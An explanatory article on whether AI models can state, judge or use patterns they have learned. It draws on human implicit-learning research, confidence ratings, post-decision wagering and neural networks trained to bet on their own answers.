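# Testing Whether an AI Model Has Explicit Knowledge of a Learned Pattern

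## What it means to know a pattern explicitly

A system can learn a pattern from examples and act on it without being able to say what the pattern is. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1960s, mostly with invented grammars, and researchers now study it in AI models, especially large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). They test whether a model that follows a pattern can also describe it, tell when it is relying on the pattern, or use the pattern for something the learning task didn't require.

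In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) showed two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, 24 sentences of an invented language. Each sentence had two phrases, each made up of a marker word followed by a content word. Certain markers went only with certain content words, so in one version of the language "alt deech erd hift" was correct and "alt hift erd deech" was not. The models then judged 96 test sentences, half of them correct. gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, so about 80% of its answers were right, compared with 50% for guessing. When Ma and Xu asked how it had decided, it described the two kinds of word in every run and got the word order partly right. It never stated which markers went with which content words, though it had rejected every sentence that broke the pairing.

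gpt-4o may have tracked the pairing in some form that it could not put into words. Or it may have rejected whatever looked unfamiliar. Wrong pairings never occurred among the examples, so a strict enough judge would reject all of them along with many correct sentences, which is roughly what happened. Ma and Xu lean towards strictness as the explanation. o3-mini was stricter still. It rejected nearly everything, and in one run it attributed its answers to "an overall impression". The experiment also does not show whether gpt-4o could have told its sound answers from its unsound ones, which is a separate ability.

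Someone who asks a model why it gave an answer, or what rules it follows, can treat the reply as information about the model only if the model has access to whatever drives its behaviour. It may not have that access. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a model to keep five banned ingredients out of its recipes and found that it could not list them when asked.

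### Learning without being able to tell

The experiments behind this line of work used strings of letters. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber used a finite-state grammar, which is like a map of one-way paths, each marked with a letter. Any walk from the entrance to an exit spells a grammatical string. One such grammar, over the letters M, R, T, V and X, produces MTTVRX and VXM but not MVRTR.

*Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure* (Dienes, 2012) describes Reber's procedure. Reber had people memorise grammatical strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. After 5 to 10 minutes he told them that rules existed, but not what the rules were, and had them sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They got 60–70% right, but at the end they found it hard to describe the grammar. Reber took this as evidence that they had learned it unconsciously, and coined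 the term "implicit learning" for this. *Methodological considerations in studying awareness during learning* (Nakamura, 2013) quotes his later definition, in which both the learning process and the resulting knowledge are largely independent of awareness.

Psychologists still dispute this claim, but even people who reject it recognise the experience. David Shanks, who holds that unconscious knowledge does not exist, once tried a standard task of this kind and found that putting what he had learned into words took "a Herculean effort of mental will" and yielded very little.

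Reber's participants clearly showed implicit sensitivity but seemed to lack explicit knowledge. Implicit sensitivity is behaviour that follows a pattern, with no sign that the system can report the pattern or judge when it is relying on it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge of a pattern that the system can state, assess or use on demand, outside the task in which it learned it. These abilities do not always occur together. Dienes cites experiments in which people could choose, on request, which of two grammars to apply while believing that they were only guessing.

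He also distinguishes judgement knowledge from structural knowledge. Suppose someone looks at the string MTTVX and calls it grammatical. Judgement knowledge is the knowledge that this string is grammatical. Structural knowledge is whatever made the judgement possible, such as the knowledge that a string can start with M, or that V and X can be next to each other. A person can be aware of having the judgement knowledge but unaware of the structural knowledge. For example, most English speakers are sure that "a big red balloon" is right and "a red big balloon" is wrong, but few could give the rule for ordering adjectives.

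If a person bets heavily on an answer or rates it as certain, this is evidence that they know the answer is right (judgement knowledge), but not that they know why (structural knowledge). To test for structural knowledge, Dienes and his colleague Ryan Scott had people choose the basis of each judgement from a short list: nothing at all, intuition, a feeling of familiarity, a memory of particular strings, or a rule they could state if asked. If the answers are better than chance, intuition and familiarity point to judgement knowledge without structural knowledge, while memories and rules point to both. People in such experiments typically attribute about 70% of their answers to guesswork, intuition or familiarity, and get around 65% right.

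For people, these labels seem to reflect a real difference. Dienes and Scott had participants generate random numbers while judging strings. The extra task, which ties up working memory, interfered with the answers that people had credited to rules or memories but not with the others. We can't assume the labels reflect the same difference in a language model. Its training text is full of people writing about hunches and familiarity, so a model that picks "intuition" from the list may be reproducing the way people talk about such tasks.

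### What a fair test has to do

Because learners could not describe the rules, Reber inferred that they did not know what they had learned. Shanks and Mark St. John challenged this inference in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994). They set two conditions that a test must meet before anyone concludes that a learner is unaware of something.

A test of whether learners are aware of what they have learned has to meet two criteria. The first, called the information criterion, is that the experimenter has to ask about the information that produced the performance. If learners improved because they picked up a simpler regularity that tends to accompany the official rule, questions about the official rule won't reveal their knowledge, however well they know the simpler one. The second, the sensitivity criterion, is that the test of awareness must be able to detect all the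 relevant conscious knowledge, or at least be as good at detecting it as the performance test is. Otherwise, learners may perform better than they can explain only because the awareness test is less sensitive.

Experimenters can easily miss the information that matters when they test people on letter strings. In Perruchet and Pacteau's *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), some people studied 20 grammatical strings, while others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, such as VX, RX and TT. The pairs could teach them nothing about the grammar except which letters may be neighbours. Both groups then judged whether the same new strings were grammatical. Excluding strings with an illegal first letter, which the pair group had no way to recognise, the string group got 59% right and the pair group got 61%.

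In a further experiment, people studied whole strings and then rated, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that each possible pair had occurred in them. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate a learner who rejects any string containing a pair they do not recognise. The simulated learner performed almost exactly as well as the real participants. Such a learner cannot answer a question about the rules of the grammar because they have no such rules, but they can say a fair amount about pairs. Reber's own participants had often mentioned pairs when describing what they had noticed.

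People who had studied whole strings had learned something about position as well as pairs. When Perruchet and Pacteau built ungrammatical strings by putting legal pairs in the wrong places, these people did badly on them but still a little better than chance. Still, the simulation shows that ordinary tests of this kind, in which nearly every wrong string contains an illegal pair, cannot distinguish knowledge of a grammar from knowledge of its fragments.

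Shanks and St. John's second example is a study that fails on both counts. Pawel Lewicki and colleagues had people press a key to show in which quarter of a screen a target had appeared. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's place on the seventh trial depended on its places on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. Over thousands of trials people became faster, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule, so they had learned something. None could report a rule, but Lewicki's team counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence of those four positions and the seventh. A partial regularity would have been enough to speed them up. When the target was in one particular quarter on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear next in two of the quarters as in the other two. Anyone who had noticed only this would have been counted as unaware. The questioning also took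 place without the screen, the keys and the rapid run of trials, which might have helped people remember what they had learned. Shanks and St. John recommend making the tests of performance and awareness as alike as possible, so that only the instructions differ.

Dienes lists further weaknesses of open questions. People hold back rules they are not confident in, and they may not mention remembered examples if they think the experimenter only wants to hear about rules. Confidence ratings avoid much of this problem, since any knowledge that people are aware of using should raise their confidence, whatever its content. Under two standard criteria based on this idea, knowledge counts as implicit if the answers people call guesses are correct more often than chance would predict, or if people are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

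The sensitivity criterion pushes experimenters towards easier tests, such as recognising a pair instead of naming one. Dienes objects that recognition and forced choice establish only that a person has some knowledge, not that they know they have it. Someone might pick out VX by the same unreflective sense of familiarity that let them sort the strings. Perruchet and Pacteau's participants did rate how sure they were, which answers part of the objection. On a scale from 1 to 6, their ratings averaged 4.4 for pairs they had seen and 3.3 for pairs they had not, so they could tell the two apart but without much certainty.

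Tests for explicit knowledge in AI models can err in either direction. An open question ("What rule were you following?") can miss explicit knowledge that the model has, and a multiple-choice question can credit the model with explicit knowledge when it is only sensitive to the pattern. If a model fails the open question but passes the multiple-choice one, the researcher has learned that the two tests can disagree, but not yet much about whether the model knows the pattern explicitly.

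### Where a language model holds a pattern

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and a very large set of numbers called weights determines what each layer does. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce while processing an input, so they differ with every input.

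A model can learn a new pattern in two ways that matter for testing. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on a narrow set of examples. With in-context learning, the model picks up the pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, as gpt-4o did with the invented language.

Dienes conjectures that people's implicit structural knowledge is typically stored in the connection strengths of a neural network. This knowledge takes effect when activity passes through the connections, and nothing needs to inspect them. If some part of the brain forms thoughts about what a person knows, it would normally receive activity from other parts but not their connection strengths. On this view, there is no reason to expect people to be aware of what their connections encode. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to fine-tuned models. A standard language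 model does not receive its own weights as input, so if it describes a habit it learned in fine-tuning, the habit must have left some trace in the activations that produce the description.

In-context learning looks more favourable to explicit knowledge, since the examples are still in the prompt when the tester asks about them. But the model can work out a rule from those examples when asked, and that rule may be correct without having influenced its earlier answers. Finding a pattern in the activations is not enough to show explicit knowledge either. Dienes adds that a person's knowledge becomes explicit only when the person also represents it as something known, either as a hypothesis or as a memory.

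Someone testing a language model can see the probability it gave to each word of its answer, which isn't possible when testing a person. For example, a model may answer "grammatical" twice, with a probability of 99% the first time and 55% the second. But this probability is not the model's report of its own confidence. The model computes a statement such as "I am 90% sure" in different steps, and that statement may not match the probability it gave to "grammatical".

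### Explicit rules, tacit knowledge and mere conformity

Everything so far concerns what a system can do with a pattern. Philosophers have also asked whether the system contains the rule at all. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes up this question for language models, using an account that Martin Davies published in 1990.

At one extreme, a system represents its rules explicitly. An old-fashioned expert system, for example, stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France in a database and looks it up when someone asks. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule, which requires only that its behaviour match the rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but it also conforms to a rule about the shape of their pupils. Its correct sorting doesn't show which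 rule, if either, it uses. W. V. Quine raised this objection against Noam Chomsky, who had credited speakers with tacit knowledge of their grammar. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the right one if many sets fit what speakers do and the speakers can't state any of them.

Davies's tacit knowledge is meant to occupy the ground in between. No one can read the rule off the system, yet something inside the system corresponds to it and guides what the system does. He sets three conditions:

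- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. A language model's words do so by convention.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that belong together must pass through a common mechanism. If a network answers "Paris" to many different sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is, one and the same component must be responsible each time. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give identical answers and fail this condition.
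- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together must share some internal property that sends them to the common mechanism.

Causal systematicity is the reply to Quine because we can test for it by altering the network's components. If we change the shared component, every answer about the Eiffel Tower should change, while answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same. In the memorising network, the same kind of change would affect only one answer.

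Davies thought that ordinary neural networks could not qualify. They represent "coffee" with somewhat different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs have no exact property in common. Budding replies that the account doesn't require an exact match. Language models turn words into lists of numbers in which similar meanings lie close together, and closeness may be enough to send similar inputs down the same path. Almost any working language model probably meets this weaker condition, so the argument depends mostly on the tampering experiments.

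Budding's main evidence there is work from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. To find activations that seemed to matter for a given fact, they corrupted the model's activations and restored them piece by piece until it gave the right answer again. They then changed the weights at that place so that the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as expected if a shared component had been responsible. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always generalise and sometimes affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

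Davies and the psychologists use "explicit" differently. For Davies, a rule is explicit if the system has it written down somewhere, while for the psychologists it depends on what the learner can report or do. A language model that answers questions about the Eiffel Tower has at most tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, yet it can state the facts when asked. The expert system has its rules written down but may be unable to judge which of its answers are sound. Evidence of tacit knowledge therefore does not show that a model can report a rule, but it can help with the information criterion. Shanks and St. John had to infer from behaviour whether people were using a grammar or its fragments, whereas a researcher can examine a model's internals to try to find out.

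Passing every test of explicit knowledge would not show whether a model has subjective experience. Research on people treats knowledge and experience together because researchers want to know what people are conscious of. Dienes defines conscious knowledge as knowledge that one is aware of having, and lets readers who find this too narrow call it "reflectively conscious" knowledge instead. Nakamura, following the philosopher Ned Block, separates access awareness, where a person can get at the content of a mental state and report it, from phenomenal awareness, the experience itself, which a person might be unable to put into words. He holds that a verbal report captures access at best. Tests of an AI model address access, meaning whether the information is available to the model for reporting, judging its own answers and use in other tasks.

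## Confidence ratings and bets: how the tests work

Someone who has learned part of an artificial grammar can use that knowledge to classify some test strings but must guess on the rest. If they are aware of having the knowledge, they can tell these cases apart and will feel surer about the strings they can classify. They mostly get those strings right, so their confidence should be higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. If they have the same knowledge without being aware of it, every answer feels like a guess, and their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

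In tests of judgement knowledge (knowing that a particular answer is right, whether or not one knows why), the subject gives an answer and then rates their confidence in it or bets on it. The researcher compares these ratings or bets with whether the answers were correct.

### Two criteria and a measure

In 1995 Dienes and colleagues proposed the two standard criteria for implicit knowledge, and *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) later applied them to bets as well as ratings. The guessing criterion tests whether the answers a subject calls guesses beat chance. The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence in right and wrong answers. If confidence is higher for the right answers, the subject has at least some judgement knowledge.

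A hypothetical subject judges 200 strings, half of them grammatical, and gets 130 right. The subject is sure of 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and calls the other 100 guesses, of which 50 are right. The guesses are at chance, so they show no implicit knowledge by the guessing criterion, and the gap between 80% and 50% indicates judgement knowledge. If 70 of the sure answers and 60 of the guesses were right instead, overall accuracy would be the same, but the subject would have some knowledge of each kind, because the guesses would be above chance and the sure answers would be more accurate than the guesses. People who learn artificial grammars usually show this second pattern.

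The guessing criterion depends on what people mean by "guess". In everyday speech, the word can include an answer that someone slightly favours, which implies some awareness. Dienes and his colleagues therefore tell participants that a guess means they know nothing at all and could just as well have flipped a coin. The scale may matter too. Tunney found in 2005 that a choice between high and low confidence detected faint awareness better than a continuous scale from 50% to 100%, though Dienes found little difference between various scales.

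Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The 30-point gap in the example is one way to measure it. Another comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. In the ordinary, "type 1" analysis, the observer has to detect something in the world, such as whether a string is grammatical. In a "type 2" analysis, they have to detect whether their own answer was right. A hit is a right answer given with high confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. The measure, type 2 d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is:

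type 2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the example, the hit rate is 80 out of 130, or 62%, and the false-alarm rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Type 2 d′ is then 0.29 − (−0.57), or 0.86. If confidence carried no information, the two rates would be equal and d′ would be zero. Saying "sure" more readily raises both rates together, so d′ should stay roughly the same. A separate number, the criterion, measures that readiness.

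Type 2 d′ also rises with accuracy on the task itself, as Fleming and Dolan (2012) point out in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*. An ideal subject, for example, might place the evidence about each string on a line, answer "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" according to which side of the midpoint it falls on, and feel sure if it falls more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. With weak evidence, this subject might get 69% of answers right and be sure of 45% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, for a type 2 d′ of 0.65. With stronger evidence, the subject would get 84% right and be sure of 59% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones. Type 2 d′ would double to 1.30 because stronger evidence moves the right answers away from the midpoint and leaves the few wrong ones near it, even though the subject's confidence makes full use of the evidence in both cases.

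If one group of subjects has a higher type 2 d′ than another, then, they may simply be better at the task. Researchers can adjust the difficulty until everyone is equally accurate, or they can use meta-d′, a measure developed by Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau. Meta-d′ is how sensitive an ideal subject would have to be on the task itself to produce the observed hit and false-alarm rates for confidence. It is on the same scale as the subject's type 1 d′, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence was as good as the evidence behind the answers allowed, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it reflected only half of that sensitivity. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject learns something more after answering, for example by noticing a slip. Both ideal subjects above have a ratio of 1. The calculation assumes that the bell-curve model fits the subject, which may not be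 true.

Metacognitive sensitivity seems to be an ability in its own right. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment in which people made visual judgements about orientation in one task and contrast in another. People's performance on one task did not predict their performance on the other, but those whose confidence was informative on one task tended to have informative confidence on the other too.

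### Putting money on an answer

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, points out that people may have little reason to report their confidence carefully, and that a rating of 8 out of 10 can mean different things to different people. Betting money might fix these problems. In a post-decision wager, the subject stakes a small or large sum on an answer they have just given, winning the stake if the answer is right and losing it if it is wrong. Subjects only need to understand how to bet, and they have a reason to use everything they know.

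Bets also suit subjects who do not understand words like "confident". Ted Ruffman and colleagues had three-year-olds bet counters on where a character in a story would go. The children tended to bet high on their wrong spoken predictions, even while they looked at the right place. Other researchers trained rhesus monkeys to bet tokens on their own perceptual and memory judgements, and the monkeys tended to bet more when they were right.

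Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, tried the method on three tasks in which people appear to perform well without knowing it. According to Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*, the stakes were about $1 or $2 in the first task, $2 or $4 in the grammar task (£1 or £2 in the original) and $20 or $40 in a card game. The neuroscientist Christof Koch summarized the main results in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*.

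GY, a man with blindsight, did the first task. Because of damage to his visual cortex, he insisted that he saw nothing in part of his visual field, though he could still detect things there. He had to say whether a faint pattern was present in that area, and he was right 70% of the time, but he placed the high bet on only 48% of his right answers. When the pattern was strong enough for him to be aware of it, he bet well.

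The grammar task followed Reber's procedure. The volunteers got 81% of the new strings right, which is unusually high for such tasks. They bet high after 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones.

The card game was the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks win money over time and two lose it, and players have to discover which are which. Persaud's players bet on each card before turning it over. They came to favour the good decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from them before they started betting high. When the experimenters stopped a group every ten cards to ask what they knew, the delay disappeared. Persaud takes this to mean that questions can change the awareness they are meant to measure. This effect may also help explain why earlier researchers, who worded their questions about the game differently, disagreed over whether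 players understood their strategy.

Persaud and colleagues also told some participants in the grammar task what the rules were. According to *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010), these participants began to bet advantageously and also judged the strings more accurately. The experimenters then showed them each string more briefly, which lowered their accuracy to that of the untaught participants. Type 2 measures require this accuracy matching, and it makes this the most informative of the three results. The taught participants bet differently from the untaught ones at the same accuracy, so betting does respond to explicit knowledge, but the comparison does not show that the untaught participants had none.

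If 81% of answers were right and the high bets were distributed as Koch reports, about 86% of the answers with high bets were right, compared with about 78% of those with low bets. The participants therefore seem to have had some judgement knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion. They also had a good deal of implicit knowledge by the guessing criterion, provided that a low bet means the same as a guess. Dienes and Seth read the data in the same way. Persaud and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that the participants "were not aware that their decisions were correct", because the participants didn't win as much as they could have.

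### What earnings hide

Winnings are a poor measure of what a bettor knows. Suppose the made-up subject with 130 right answers out of 200 now bets 1 or 2 on each answer at even odds. The table compares that subject, who bets high on the answers they are sure of, with three equally accurate bettors.

| Bettor | High bets: right / wrong | Low bets: right / wrong | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
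| Bets high when sure | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 120 |
| Always bets high | 130 / 70 | none | 120 |
| Bets high on a random half | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 | about 90 |
| Bets high only when certain, and is never wrong then | 50 / 0 | 80 / 70 | 110 |

Someone who always bets high shows no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, yet earns as much as someone who can. The bettor in the last row bets high on 50 answers, all of them correct, and earns less than either. At even odds, a higher stake raises expected earnings whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so betting low helps only on answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. Researchers therefore need to look at which answers received high bets as well as at total earnings.

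A person who always bets high may have realised that they are right more often than not, which is a good reason to raise the stake every time. They can know this about their overall performance without any sense of which answers are correct. Someone who bets high out of recklessness would produce the same record.

Colin Clifford and colleagues pointed out that always betting high is the best policy in Persaud's design whether or not the subject's knowledge is conscious. It loses nothing on average if the subject is at chance, and it wins money if they are above chance. People rarely do it. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher reported that only 2 of more than 100 people did so, even with encouragement. On Koch's figures, the participants in Persaud's grammar task won about £92 for every hundred answers, when always betting high would have won them £124. Either they did not know how good their answers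 were or something other than expected winnings guided their bets.

### Fear of losing

Schurger and Sher suggested that people may bet low because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys winning it. Raising the stake from 1 to 2 gives a bettor a chance p of winning one more unit and a chance 1 − p of losing one more. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the raise is worthwhile only if p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. Someone might sort letter strings with the typical accuracy of 65% and know their accuracy, but be unable to tell which answers were correct. They would bet low every time, and a researcher applying the guessing criterion would conclude that their knowledge was implicit.

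Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested whether the size of the stakes alone can change the result. Thirteen people briefly saw four letters, followed by a mask, and judged whether the letters formed a word. They then placed a low bet of 50p or a high bet, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. Each person did 2,880 trials over two days. The experimenters paid out on one random trial per block so that they could afford large stakes.

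The participants were equally good at spotting words whatever the stakes, but the larger the high bet, the less often they placed it after a right answer. This held even for the strings that were easiest to see. The model that best fitted their choices gave losses a weight of 2.74 relative to gains, on average, and the weight varied from 1.94 to 4.53 between people. In the simple calculation above, a weight of 2.74 would mean that a high bet is worthwhile only above a 73% chance of being right, and a weight of 4.53 only above 82%. (Their model also assumes that each extra pound matters less than the one before, so these figures are rough.)

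Most of the change was in the criterion, as people became more reluctant to bet high on anything. That alone would leave type 2 d′ a safe measure, but for the hardest strings it fell from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. Fleming and Dolan leave the cause open, but suggest that the prospect of large sums may have interfered with people's monitoring of their own answers, though it did not affect the answers themselves. A researcher who compared these two conditions without knowing about the stakes would conclude that the participants had become less aware of what they saw.

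This makes GY's case look weaker. He bet high on 48% of his right answers, which Persaud and colleagues treated as no better than chance. But that share depends on how willing someone is to bet high, and Fleming and Dolan could move it up or down by changing the stakes. The more relevant comparison is with how often he bet high on his wrong answers. Clifford and colleagues also reproduced GY's betting with a signal detection model in which the answer and the bet draw on the same sensory evidence. Persaud replies that wagering does not assume that people use different evidence for the two. If GY used the same evidence, he used it well to answer and badly to bet, which Persaud finds hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness.

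Loss aversion is one such explanation. GY was right 70% of the time, below the 73% at which the average participant in Fleming and Dolan's experiment would have found a high bet worthwhile. Persaud's proposed control, testing the same person under other conditions, does not settle the matter. GY did bet high when patterns were clear, but even a very loss-averse person would do that. Loss aversion explains the grammar task less well. The answers that got low bets there were right about 78% of the time, so an average loss-averse person who knew this would have bet high on them. Participants probably underestimated how good their answers were, and to that extent they lacked judgement knowledge.

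### Ratings, sweets and cards

If betting leads people to reveal knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves, bets should track accuracy more closely than ratings do. Dienes and Seth compared the two methods with 70 students, who memorised strings from one of two grammars and then sorted 60 new strings, half from each grammar. After each answer, 40 of the students staked one or two sweets on it, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree.

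Both groups got about two-thirds of the strings right. High-bet answers were right about 10 percentage points more often than low-bet answers, and "sure" answers were right about 15 points more often than "guess" answers. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, but the data rule out any substantial advantage for bets. The students who bet sweets were also more cautious. They bet low on 63% of their answers, while those giving ratings called only 46% of theirs guesses. Real money would probably not have widened the gap for bets, since it was 8 points in Persaud's grammar task, which used stakes of £1 and £2.

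To measure attitudes to risk, Dienes and Seth asked most of the students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. Among students who bet sweets, the more cautious had lower type 2 d′ scores, but there was no reliable relationship among those who gave ratings. Although these comparisons involved only 30 and 20 people, they suggest that a bet partly measures how someone feels about gambling.

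Dienes and Seth then designed a bet in which participants could win a sweet but not lose one. After judging a string, each of 30 new participants shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and one "NO SWEET", and picked one. They could then bet on their judgement and win a sweet if it was right, or bet on the card and have a 50:50 chance of winning. If they had no preference, they had to bet on the card. Betting on the card implies that they thought their judgement was no more reliable than a coin flip, and this measure depends little on what each participant means by "guess".

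The participants chose the card on 28% of trials, far less often than the other students had bet low or claimed to be guessing. Their judgements on those trials were still right 58% of the time, so they gave up sweets they could have won. When they stood by their judgement, it was right 75% of the time. Attitudes to risk made no detectable difference. Choosing the card is better evidence of implicit knowledge than betting low, because caution can't explain it.

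People might still have felt sure briefly and lost the feeling by the time they chose. Mealor and Dienes (2012), in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, addressed this by having participants judge the string and choose the bet with a single key press while the string was still on the screen. The results were similar. Judgements were right 73% of the time when people bet on them and 60% of the time when they preferred the random draw. They preferred the draw on 42% of trials.

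In a second experiment, Mealor and Dienes showed one group each string for half a second and made them respond at once, while another group saw it for five seconds and could take as long as they liked. When people bet on their judgements, they were right 81% of the time without time pressure and 60% with it, but when they preferred the random draw, the figures were 61% and 58%. Mealor and Dienes conclude that the choice of bet separates two kinds of knowledge, one of which is ready within half a second and gains little from further thought. This is plausible, but the groups had only 12 and 15 people, and accuracy that starts at 61% has little room to fall. They also acknowledge that time pressure may have impaired both kinds of knowledge in proportion.

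### What a bet is evidence of

Persaud and colleagues called their method a direct measure of awareness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagreed in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008). He argued that a person who bets is judging how reliable their answer is, which is different from experiencing the pattern on the screen. Persaud quotes Seth as saying that "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job". On this view, researchers can learn about experience from a bet only if they have a theory that connects the two.

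Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2008), in *Commentary to Note by Seth*, replied that experiments show what wagering measures. Persaud had also turned a version of the objection against confidence ratings. He told Scientific American that people rating their confidence have to look inward and compare the decision with others, so the rating shows whether they are "aware of their awareness", and that a bet avoids this step. But deciding how much to stake on an answer also requires some estimate of whether it is right, so it is hard to see how betting avoids the step. Persaud's experiments did show that bets respond to teaching and to the quality of the evidence. This supports bets as a measure of what people know about their answers, which Seth did not dispute.

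If betting and seeing are different, people should respond differently when asked about each. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 36 people. They had to identify a shape (circle, square, diamond or triangle) shown for 16 to 192 milliseconds before a mask covered it. One group of 12 then rated how clearly they had seen the shape, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Another group rated their confidence in their answer, and the third bet 5, 10, 15 or 20 imaginary euros on it.

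All three groups did better than chance (25%) even when they gave the lowest rating or bet. But the people who reported no experience of the shape were right only 27.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for those who were not at all confident and 42.0% for those who bet the minimum. By the guessing criterion, the bettors would seem to have far more implicit knowledge than the people who rated clarity, although the task was identical. The bettors also rarely used the middle stakes, while the clarity ratings were more graded and predicted accuracy better. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that wagering captures the least of what people are aware of. Their bettors had no real money to lose, so caution about losses may not fully explain this. People may treat betting as a game, and their bets then depend as much on their strategy as on what they saw.

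The clarity scale has no obvious counterpart for letter strings, because everyone can see them clearly. The person instead lacks a sense of whether a string follows the rules, which confidence ratings or bets without losses measure more directly. For the same reason, Seth's objection does little to weaken the case for using bets in research on learned patterns. Testing whether a subject can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones is a test of judgement, not experience. Dienes and Seth note that simple learning programs can learn to bet advantageously without being conscious.

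Like a confidence rating, even a perfect record of bets is evidence only of judgement knowledge. Bets can separate pure guesses from judgements based on rules, memories or feelings of familiarity, but they can't distinguish among those three. Dienes, Scott and Seth, in *Subjective measures of implicit knowledge that go beyond confidence*, call confidence ratings vital but incomplete. They would add Dienes and Scott's question about the basis of each judgement, along with ratings of feelings such as familiarity.

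## Small neural networks trained to bet on their own answers

In 2007 psychologists in Brussels began giving neural networks a version of the betting test that Persaud had given people. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) starts from the idea that a network can contain knowledge that it cannot use as knowledge. Its example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986. Hinton trained the network to name a relative when given a person and a relationship, such as "Roberto" for "Maria" and "wife". Each name had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian. Even so, some of the network's hidden units (the ones between input and output) came to respond to features such as nationality and age. The network could use this information only to name relatives. Cleeremans and colleagues describe this as "knowledge in the network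 rather than knowledge for the network", a phrase borrowed from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith.

Their remedy was to add a second network that takes the first network's states as input. The first, here called the task network, learns the task, and the second, the betting network, learns to judge the task network's answers.

In the betting simulation, the task network learned to recognise the ten digits from seven inputs, one for each bar of a digital watch display. The betting network received the activity of the task network's 100 hidden units and had two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. It was trained to bet high when the task network had named the digit correctly and low when it had not.

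Cleeremans and colleagues counted a bet as good if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. Early in training, the task network got most digits wrong and the betting network mostly bet low, so most bets were good. Late in training, most answers were right and most bets were high, so most bets were good again. Around the 40th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), the task network was right half the time, and the share of good bets fell to 50%, which is chance. At that point, knowing how often the answers are right doesn't help, so a bettor can do well only by knowing which ones are right. The betting network seems to have learned the task network's overall success rate first. The later improvement in its bets is hard to interpret, because always betting high would also have produced more good bets as the task network improved.

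### What the betting network receives

Pasquali and colleagues then simulated all three tasks from Persaud's 2007 study. For the blindsight and artificial grammar tasks, the task network was an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input at its output. The grammar version had an output unit for each possible letter at each position in the string, and the most active unit at each position determined the letter. A network trained on grammatical strings should reproduce new grammatical strings better than ungrammatical ones, so the network counts as accepting a string if it reproduces it and rejecting it otherwise.

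A layer of comparator units then subtracts each output from the matching input. Suppose TSXVPP goes in and TSXVPT comes out. The differences are small at the first five positions and large at the sixth. Two betting units, one for high and one for low, each add up these differences with their own weights, and the more active unit decides the bet. The comparator's wiring is fixed, so only the weights leading to the betting units have to be learned. *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2009), an earlier conference version, calls the comparator part of the system innate.

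For the grammar task, Pasquali and colleagues trained the betting network before giving it any strings from the grammar. They showed the system random patterns and let the task network learn from only half of them, so that it reproduced some patterns well and others badly. They trained the betting network to bet high when the task network's output matched its input and low when it didn't. They then reset the task network, froze the betting network and trained the task network on strings from the grammar. The betting network therefore had to judge answers on material it hadn't been trained on. In the blindsight simulation, by contrast, both networks learned together on the patterns that later appeared in the test.

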